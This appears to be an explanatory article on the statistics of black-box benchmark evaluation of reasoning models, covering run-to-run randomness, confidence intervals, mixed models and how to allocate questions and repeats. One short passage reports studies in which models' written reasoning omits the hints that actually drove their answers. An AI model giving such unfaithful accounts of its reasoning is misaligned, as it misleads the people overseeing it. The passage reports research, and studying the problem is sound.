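# Statistical evaluation of reasoning models as black boxes: methods and limits

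## What does it mean to evaluate a reasoning model as a black box?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate intermediate steps before its final answer. Given a hard mathematics problem, it may write pages of trial and error before answering. OpenAI released an early and influential example, o1, in preview in September 2024, and by late 2026 the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way. Most people who buy, regulate or study these models cannot see their weights (the numbers that training sets) or their internal activity, so they send questions and count how many answers are right. Judging a model from its inputs and outputs alone is called black-box evaluation.

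Counting correct answers is easy, but deciding what the count is evidence for is harder, because the evaluator has only a sample of the questions they could have asked and of the answers the model could have given.

### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next step. A reasoning model writes out some working before its answer, whereas an ordinary chat model starts answering almost immediately.

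DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, is well documented because its developers let readers see its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that this reasoning follows a regular structure. The model states the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches an interim solution and then reexamines it, sometimes many times, before answering. Much of this reexamination repeats earlier reasoning, which they call rumination. They also found that each problem had a range of reasoning lengths that gave the best accuracy, and that accuracy fell beyond that range.

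Reasoning models learn to work through problems mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a rule scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to a high score. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1, the rule rewarded correct answers and the required format.

Because the software draws tokens at random, two attempts at the same question can diverge early and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. Horace He (2025), in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to an open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000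 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The variation came from the server. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When He substituted arithmetic routines whose order does not depend on the load, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment ran the model with its reasoning mode off and counted distinct texts, not wrong answers, so it does not measure how much a test score would change. But an outside customer cannot control the server's load, and so cannot rely on repeatable answers even at temperature zero.

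### What an evaluator can set and see

The evaluator chooses the questions, the wording of the prompt around them and how many times the model attempts each one. The company serving the model decides what else the evaluator can control.

Some models no longer let evaluators set the temperature. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for running evaluations. Its documentation page, UK AISI's *Reasoning*, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects any temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports one. Evaluators can't reduce the randomness of such models' outputs by lowering the temperature, so they have to measure it.

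Companies instead offer a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much reasoning the model does. In OpenAI's developer guide the levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. UK AISI lists the default as medium for GPT-6 Astra, high for Claude Fable 5.1 and max for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, so a comparison of the three "at default settings" compares three different levels of effort. Models also do not always follow the requested level. DeepSeek's v4-pro currently runs low-effort requests at high effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning entirely on prompts that look easy.

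Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, describes effort as "soft guidance" but the token limit as a hard ceiling. The limit covers the hidden working as well as the visible answer, so a model can use up its tokens and return nothing. OpenAI advises allowing at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. Marking blank responses wrong is defensible if the published result states the limit, because the score then describes the model under that limit. The score also depends on effort, prompt wording and everything else in this list, so the published result should state those too.

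A black-box evaluator receives the model's answer, usually a count of the tokens used, and sometimes an account of the reasoning. OpenAI's interface does not return the reasoning text. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The evaluator may use any reasoning a provider returns, because it is an output like any other. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through restricted interfaces that withhold the model's internal states and the raw scores behind its token probabilities.

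### Four questions, three runs

Suppose an evaluator asks a model four questions, three times each. A run is one pass through all the questions. A grader marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

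For the question in each row, the model has a *success probability*, which is the chance that a fresh attempt is correct. The evaluator never sees this probability, and the row mean is a poor estimate of it with only three attempts. On question 2, a model with a success probability of 0.4 would get exactly two of three attempts right 29% of the time, and a model with a success probability of 0.9 would do so 24% of the time. The model may also be able to answer question 4 despite the zeros in the last row, since a model with a success probability of 0.2 would fail all three attempts about half the time.

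The *mean score* is the average of all twelve cells, 50%. An evaluator who ran the model only once would have reported 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the run.

Scores in the table vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder for the model than others (question variance), and answers to the same question differ between attempts (answer variance). More runs average out the answer variance but not the question variance, which only more questions can reduce.

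*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The four row means lie 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.5 away from the overall mean. The squared distances add up to 0.556, and dividing by three (one less than the number of questions, a standard correction when the mean comes from the same data) gives a variance of 0.185. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.43.

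The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the mean score over many repetitions of the evaluation, here with new questions and answers each time. It equals the standard deviation of the individual question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. In this example it is 0.43/√4, or about 22 percentage points.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 8% to 92%. If many evaluators each drew their own questions and answers and used this method, about 95% of their ranges should contain the true value, though any single range either contains it or does not. With only four questions, the method falls short of 95% because it relies on a large-sample approximation, so small tests need other formulas. Still, the width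 of the range correctly suggests how little four questions can establish.

Three answers to one question provide less information about the model's accuracy on other questions than single answers to three different questions would. Treating the twelve cells as separate observations therefore gives a standard error of 15 points and a range of 20% to 80%, which is too narrow.

For years, developers usually published one percentage per test, often from a single run, and set the highest in bold. Among the exceptions, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, popularised confidence intervals for its ratings, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included simple ones for question-and-answer tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and should be analysed as other sciences analyse theirs. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treated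 a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population and split each question's score into a probability of success plus random variation. The rest of the statistical method follows from that step. Miller also judged that the Llama 3 intervals were probably too narrow on some tests and too wide on others, and recommended reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

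Uptake has been partial. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated testing, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, is a recent example of common practice. It gives the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores over three runs of each test. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than a point between runs, and the tests with the most variable scores tended to be small. This is more information than most readers used to get. But all three runs used the same questions, so the standard deviation measures how much the score would vary if the test were rerun, not how much it would vary with a different set of questions.

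### What stays hidden

A high score may reflect recall if the test questions were in the model's training data, and developers seldom disclose enough for an evaluator to check. Marjanović and colleagues described the training data as unknown even for DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) worked out what can be guaranteed when an evaluator sees only a model's outputs on questions that may have been in its training set. Accurate evaluation is then possible if and only if the distribution of questions is close to having "small support", meaning that nearly all the questions the model could be asked come from a limited stock. Open-ended mathematics and programming hardly fit that description. The theorem rules out a general guarantee without implying that any particular score is inflated.

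The causes of an individual answer are also hidden, and the visible reasoning is an unreliable guide to them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options. The cues swayed the answers of models prompted to explain themselves, but the explanations never mentioned them. Models trained to reason seem to do better, though still not well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that such models acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore miss the hint in most cases, and someone reading only a summary of it has even less direct evidence.

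An evaluator cannot always be sure which model answered. Some providers change models openly, as Mistral did when it retired its Magistral models and redirected requests for them to newer ones. But a provider could also quietly serve a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined whether test scores would reveal such a substitution. They can reveal a clearly weaker model, but auditors can rarely run enough repeats to detect a quantized copy, and if the provider does not disclose the temperature, a low score could also be due to that setting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting substitutions that needs only one call to the provider per prompt.

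### Three senses of quality

"Quality" can mean at least three things for a reasoning model, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Accuracy* is the average success probability over a defined population of questions. The choice of population matters because a claim about only the test's questions requires a different calculation from a claim about all similar questions.

*Reliability* is whether the model performs consistently when people use it, both across repeated attempts and in conditions the test did not include. A model that always solves questions 1 and 2 and never solves 3 and 4 has the same 50% accuracy as a model with an even chance on all four. Users can learn which questions to avoid giving the first model. They can't do this with the second, but if they can check its answers, they can keep asking until one passes. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) describes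 a milder real case. On two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Their answers to a given question varied less between attempts on the table set than on the argument set.

In comments on the NIST draft, Princeton researchers called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and asked for reliability to be a separate objective. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) makes the related argument that deployers need to know how much both quality and cost vary across repeated runs of the same task, which a single average doesn't show.

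*Soundness* is whether the steps support the conclusion. The grader in the table checked only final answers, so a right number reached through two errors that cancel gets the same score of 1 as a proof. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training reward would have given a faulty chain the same score as a valid one if both used the correct format and ended in the right number.

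## Does a score describe the test's own questions or all questions like them?

An evaluator has to decide which population of questions a score describes before putting an interval around it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two choices. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's average success probability on the fixed questions of a test. *Generalized accuracy* is its average success probability on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The mean score is a natural estimate of both, but its margin of error can easily be three times as large for generalized accuracy.

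### Which decisions need which

Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the particular questions matter. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives three examples: reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds a driving theory test whose questions are public, and famous open problems. For an open problem such as whether P equals NP, how the model would do on a similar conjecture matters little.

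Most other decisions need generalized accuracy. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors will never send it the questions in the test. Research claims usually need generalized accuracy too. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* gives the example of whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, which is a question about problems in general. An evaluator who can't decide which accuracy to estimate can use an interval with a finite-sample proof for randomly drawn questions. According to the same paper, such an interval remains valid for the fixed questions, though it is wider than necessary. Using an interval for the fixed questions to describe other questions is a worse mistake, because the interval is normally too narrow.

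### Where the two margins of error come from

Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times. On a question with success probability p, a single answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. Averaging K independent answers divides the variance by K, and averaging over n questions divides it by n again. If the questions stay the same from one repetition to the next, the variance of the mean score is therefore

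(mean answer variance) / (nK).

Differences in difficulty don't enter into it, because every repetition includes the same hard questions.

For generalized accuracy, each imagined repetition uses new questions, and some draws are easier than others. The variance becomes

(question variance) / n + (mean answer variance) / (nK).

Miller derived the same split. Wang measured both parts on many tests and calls them data noise and prediction noise. K appears only in the answer term, so the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows.

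If a test has 30 questions with 16 answers to each, and the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the mean answer variance is 1/6. The variance of benchmark accuracy is then (1/6)/480, or 0.00035, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the question term adds (1/12)/30, or 0.00278, which raises the standard error to 5.6 points. With a score of 50%, the 95% interval is 46% to 54% for these 30 questions and 39% to 61% for all questions like them. Even unlimited answers to each question would only reduce the 5.6 points to 5.3.

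For right-or-wrong scoring, the two variances always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success probability. In the example, 1/12 and 1/6 add up to 1/4. One run isn't enough to estimate how that total divides, which determines how much repeated answers reduce the standard error. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has a question variance of 0.25, so with 30 questions its standard error for generalized accuracy is 9.1 points no matter how many times it answers each one. For a model with a 50% chance of solving every question, 16 answers to each bring the standard error down to 2.3 points.

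Real models tend towards the all-or-nothing pattern. Wang pooled models of similar accuracy and found that their success probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, more so for better models. A beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m fitted well. Under that distribution, question variance and answer variance are equal, so the standard errors in the 30-question example would be 1.6 points for the test's own questions and 6.7 points for all questions like them.

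Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers steadier without making its score more precise. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which success probabilities are evenly spread at the normal temperature. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating the answers no longer helps. In another of Miller's examples, the same change raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring.

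### Estimating the split from actual answers

An evaluator has to estimate both variances from the answers. In the earlier example, the model answered four questions three times each and got three, two, one and none of the answers right. The variance of the four question averages is 0.185, but this overstates the question variance because an average of only three answers also varies by chance.

The correction uses the variance of the answers within each question. Those variances are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 (dividing by K − 1, here two), with a mean of 0.167. Averaging three answers divides this by three, giving 0.056, and subtracting that from 0.185, the variance of the question averages, leaves a question variance of 0.130. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(0.167/12), about 12 points. For generalized accuracy it is still 22 points, because the standard deviation of the question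 averages divided by √n already includes variance both between and within questions. Treating the twelve answers as separate observations gave 15 points, which is not the correct standard error for either kind of accuracy.

The correction can matter even on large tests, because each question contributes the same bias and adding questions doesn't remove it. Wang estimated the question variance of the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each problem. Leaving out the correction produced an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

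Many developers estimate answer variance by running the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang simulated this with 100 questions, five runs and a success probability of one half on every question. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the question-level results of the same runs. Developers who have the question-level results can compute the better estimate without more runs.

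### NIST's 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, NIST compares three ways of computing a 95% interval. The *simple average* is the mean score with its ordinary standard error. The *regression-free* method also averages scores, but uses repeated answers and a standard error that matches the kind of accuracy being estimated. The *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) fits an equation to the answers.

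| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, and the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid, and much narrower | Valid, and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, but needs more assumptions |

The accuracy estimates were similar, so the choice of method mainly affected the stated uncertainty. The formulas predict most of this pattern. In the 30-question example, a simple average of one answer per question would give a standard error of 9.1 points, whether the evaluator wanted the accuracy on those 30 questions or on all questions like them. With sixteen answers per question and the right formulas, the standard error is 1.9 points for the 30 questions and 5.6 points for all questions like them.

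NIST also found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalized accuracy did not. Wang illustrates how this can happen with two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and each give the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, since rerunning the test would not change either score. But on a new set of 100 questions, each model's number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence of which model would score higher.

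The conflict can also arise with bigger gaps. Suppose two models score 54% and 46% on 30 questions, with 16 answers per question. Suppose also that each model's success probabilities are spread roughly evenly, as above, and that the two models' probabilities are moderately correlated across questions (0.5). The 95% interval for the gap is then 3 to 13 points in benchmark accuracy, but −4 to 20 points in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard for that test could fairly rank the first model higher, but a buyer would have no firm basis for choosing between them.

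### How a mixed model works

In its simplest form, a GLMM for test scores has one equation:

logit(p) = model effect + question effect.

Here p is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A logit can take any value, so effects can be added on this scale without producing a probability above 1. Probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73% have logits of about −1, 0 and 1.

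The analyst estimates each model effect as a separate number, called a fixed effect. The analyst treats question effects as random effects, assuming they come from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimating its standard deviation from the data. This distribution represents the wider population of questions. "Mixed" means that the analysis includes both fixed and random effects.

Suppose a model's effect is 1 and the question effects have a standard deviation of 2. The model then has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 27% for one that is a standard deviation harder and 95% for one that is a standard deviation easier. Its generalized accuracy is the average of this chance over the whole distribution of questions, about 65%. This is lower than 73% because the chance falls more on harder questions than it rises on easier ones.

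Analysts can add further terms. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared six Gemini models using random effects for 428 questions and for the nine subtests containing them. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a similar equation to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers.

The question effects also show which kinds of questions are hard for models. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labeled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and fit for experts had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people. An extreme question effect can also point to a faulty question.

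A GLMM can also separate question variance from answer variance. NIST used one to compare BIG-Bench Hard's problems about tables with its problems about invalid arguments. The table problems had steadier answers but varied more from one question to another. When two tasks have the same average score, their question and answer variances add up to about the same total, so the task with less of one must have more of the other.

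### What the equation assumes

The simple equation ranks questions from easy to hard in the same order for every model, which would be wrong for a model with unusually thorough training in chemistry. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) relaxes this constraint by adding interactions, which are extra terms for particular combinations, such as a model and a question. Estimating these terms requires more data.

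The equation also assumes that answers are independent after accounting for the model and the question, which is doubtful when several questions concern the same passage. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists similar assumptions behind methods that use answer patterns to find faulty questions. It also repeats an old complaint from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, that users of one such method rarely test its strong assumptions about distributions.

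Wang is sceptical of item response models, which also describe answers in terms of ability and difficulty, and cites earlier work in which they performed poorly on language models. When answer variance is high, a few answers can't reliably show that a question is flawed, so an unusual question effect is a reason to read the question before deciding whether to delete it.

The analyst can test some of these assumptions by simulating answers from the fitted equation and checking whether they resemble the real ones, particularly in how many questions a model always or never solves. The analyst can also compare the GLMM's estimate of generalized accuracy with the plain mean score. According to NIST, the two should be similar when the equation is well specified, so a large gap suggests that it is not.

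### HiBayES, a Bayesian relative

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from UK AISI, fits equations of the same family by Bayesian methods. The analyst begins with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. One of the paper's priors for average performance is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the logit scale, which puts 95% of the probability between about 12% and 88% accuracy. The analyst then updates the prior with the data to get a *posterior* distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior's probability, so the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that interval if the prior and the equation are right.

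HiBayES groups answers by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. The estimate at each level also uses data from the level above, so the estimate for a subject with few answers moves towards the average of its domain. This is called *partial pooling*, and it should help most when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which can be that small because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

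Their first demonstration is less persuasive. It uses the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The Bayesian 95% credible intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues call conventional standard errors misleadingly narrow by comparison, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by construction. With this much data, the ordinary 95% formula gives nearly the same intervals, 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning.

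HiBayES also argues that the raw average over all the questions overstates the model's overall performance. That average is about 78%, because 84% of the questions are about reasoning, whereas HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds. But 78% is a good estimate for someone whose questions come in the same proportions. The disagreement is over which population of questions to describe, which a more complex equation can't settle.

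HiBayES is more convincing on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 results from four models, two of them at more than one level of reasoning effort. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed, and an ordinary binomial equation fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial version, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a distribution that can pile up near 0 and 1, did better on a standard measure of how well an equation should predict new data. A standard mixed model may therefore fit results from other agent tasks poorly too.

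The framework treats two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can miss a real difference, because if the first model's interval is 40% to 60% and the second's is 48% to 52%, the first could still be eight points better.

### Nobody drew the questions at random

Both the formula for generalized accuracy and the mixed model assume that the questions are a random sample from a population. Test makers rarely draw one. They write questions, collect them from exams and discard the ones they dislike. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking what was easy to get. The objection is that without a random draw there may be no definite population, and the question variance then describes repetitions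 of a draw that never happened.

Selection can also bias the score. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. Suppose, for example, that a model's success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the test makers keep only the questions it fails on one attempt. Its average success probability is one half on the original pool and one third on the questions they keep. With 1,000 of those questions and one new answer to each, the standard error would be only 1.5 points, but the score would be about 17 points below the model's accuracy on the original pool.

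One option is to estimate the score on the available questions alone. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat the questions in a set of benchmarks as the whole population and ask the model only some of them. The evaluator draws those questions at random, so random sampling doesn't have to be assumed. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the total error into two parts. One comes from asking only some of the available questions, and it disappears once the evaluator has asked them all. The other comes from treating the available questions as a sample from a larger population, and it remains. Wu and colleagues' approach is sound, but it leaves out this second error, so it can't help the hospital, which needs to know about questions outside the collection.

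Another reply is to keep the population but define it narrowly. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, treats its writing tasks as a random sample only of timed tasks like those in one English exam. For SimpleQA, the population would be the questions that the same makers would have produced by the same procedure, including the filter. This population is narrower than "factual knowledge" but definite, and someone could test whether the score generalizes to it by repeating the procedure and comparing the scores.

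The most convincing reply is to use a population of questions that actually exists. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends specifying a probability distribution over tasks, instead of treating a list of benchmarks as a population, and declaring the target before the analysis. The hospital could draw questions at random from those its doctors asked last month. The formula for generalized accuracy would then apply to all of last month's questions, although next month's might differ.

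Many tests use questions that weren't randomly sampled. Leaving out the question variance is still a mistake if the reader wants to know about other questions, because it assumes that a different set of equally good questions would give the same score. The wider interval that includes this variance is a better rough guide, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Test makers who deliberately spread their questions over many topics may get less variation than a random draw would, and those who take many questions from a few sources may get much more. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that ignoring such concentration reduced the intervals' coverage from 99% to 54% on one mathematics test.

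Applying the result to a different kind of question requires a separate argument. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little without reason to think the benchmark predicts performance on related real tasks, and that such a reason is rarely available. That evidence has to come from outside the test, such as from the model's record on the real tasks. In the 30-question example, the evaluator can defend a range of 46% to 54% for those questions under the tested settings. The wider range of 39% to 61% holds for other questions only to the extent that the 30 resemble a random sample of them.

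## How many questions, how many answers to each, and from how many sources?

An evaluator who can collect 400 answers can ask 400 questions once each or 100 questions four times each. Asking 400 questions gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy, because both plans reduce the effect of answer variance equally but more questions also reduce the effect of question variance. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 400.

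Evaluators often can't add questions, though. A published test has a fixed number, and new hard questions need experts to write and check them. Evaluators can then choose only how many times to ask each question they have.

### What repeated answers buy

Miller calculated how much sampling several answers to each question reduces the variance of the mean score when the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K answers to each question, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer.

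| Answers per question | Variance, relative to one answer | Cut in variance | Interval width, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |

Sampling a second answer to each question gives half of the variance reduction that repetition can give. Miller recommends raising K, the number of answers per question, only until the mean answer variance divided by K is much smaller than the question variance.

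Real tests can offer less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, five times each under each of two prompts. They calculated a ceiling for each model, which is the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of its score:

1 + (mean answer variance) / (question variance).

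In Miller's example the ceiling is 3. On the programming problems, the median ceiling across models was 1.34, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so repetition could reduce noise only on the remaining 20% or so. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the ceiling was 1.54, so repetition could narrow its interval by at most 19%.

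Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many evaluations use. A higher temperature, or a test with more problems of medium difficulty, would raise the ceiling. AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, may also vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked, and the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently, that implies a mean answer variance above 0.11, about twice the typical value on the LeetCode problems.

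### Three, ten and thirty runs

*ReasonBENCH* has some of the most extensive data on repeated runs, with 12 models each run 30 times on six tests. The median width of the 95% interval was about 5 points after three runs, 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after thirty. Tripling the number of runs from ten to thirty narrowed the interval by a factor of 1.7, which matches the expected factor of √3.

These intervals come from resampling the runs while keeping the questions fixed, so they describe benchmark accuracy. The six tests had between 50 and 109 questions. On a test of 100 questions with evenly spread success probabilities, the interval for generalized accuracy would stay more than 11 points wide no matter how many runs were done.

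Repeating a test can also change how models rank. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in two languages and two prompt styles, running each combination three times to produce twelve single-run leaderboards. Ten of the twelve had at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. Using two runs removed about 83% of these inversions, and they recommend at least two.

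The result is less alarming than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap between near-equals is enough for a leaderboard to count as inverted. The reference ranking also includes the single run under test, and three runs are guaranteed to agree with it. None of the significance tests against the top model, Grok 4, changed outcome between one run and three. The swaps show that the order of closely matched models in a single run means little, but a stable order after three runs doesn't establish that the models differ.

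Their estimate of the gain in precision is hard to interpret. They report that the standard error fell by about 5% from one run to three, but also that it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would be a fall of 42%. The consistency they measured between runs suggests a fall of about 11% for generalized accuracy. If the true figure is 5% or 11%, repeating the runs narrows the confidence interval only a little.

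### Repeating only some of the questions

A second answer to each question also lets the evaluator separate question variance from answer variance. Both the ceiling and the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy require that separation. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the split roughly, and they consider estimating it a better reason to repeat runs than improving precision.

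An evaluator can repeat only some of the questions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, or 4,400 outcomes, and an evaluator who can collect only 1,100 of them. If the five outcomes of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average of the 4,400. But an evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell whether they agree, and so has to report a wide interval. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once, run 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and count how often the two runs disagree. If they rarely disagree, the evaluator can report a narrow interval.

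In a replay of recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than drawing 1,100 of the outcomes at random, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Its coverage guarantee holds even if runs of the same task depend on one another. However, the method mainly estimates the average of the 4,400 planned outcomes, which is a more limited target than the model's accuracy on fresh attempts and much more limited than its accuracy on other tasks.

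Spare calls can also be used to try different wordings of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compares ways of dividing model calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Adding questions helps only until the test has no more. Dividing the calls among questions and prompt wordings roughly halved the error, though accuracy varied only from about 84% to 85% across wordings.

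### Why not lower the temperature?

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeating questions, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature. As Miller's true-or-false examples showed, a lower temperature can turn answer variance into question variance, which repetition can't reduce. In the example where the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, the question variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance of a single answer falls slightly, but only because the expected score has changed, so the evaluator gets a slightly more precise estimate of a different quantity.

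Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the randomness. *ReasonBENCH* compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for several prompting and search strategies and found about as much variation between runs at 0 as at 0.7. It doesn't establish the cause, which could be the provider's servers or random choices within the strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues also found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues expect that a lower temperature would reduce the noise in their study without changing the ranking, but they ran everything at 0.7 and say this needs testing.

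*ReasonBENCH* also found, across three models with ten runs at each setting, that higher reasoning effort used more tokens without reliably improving accuracy or reducing the variation.

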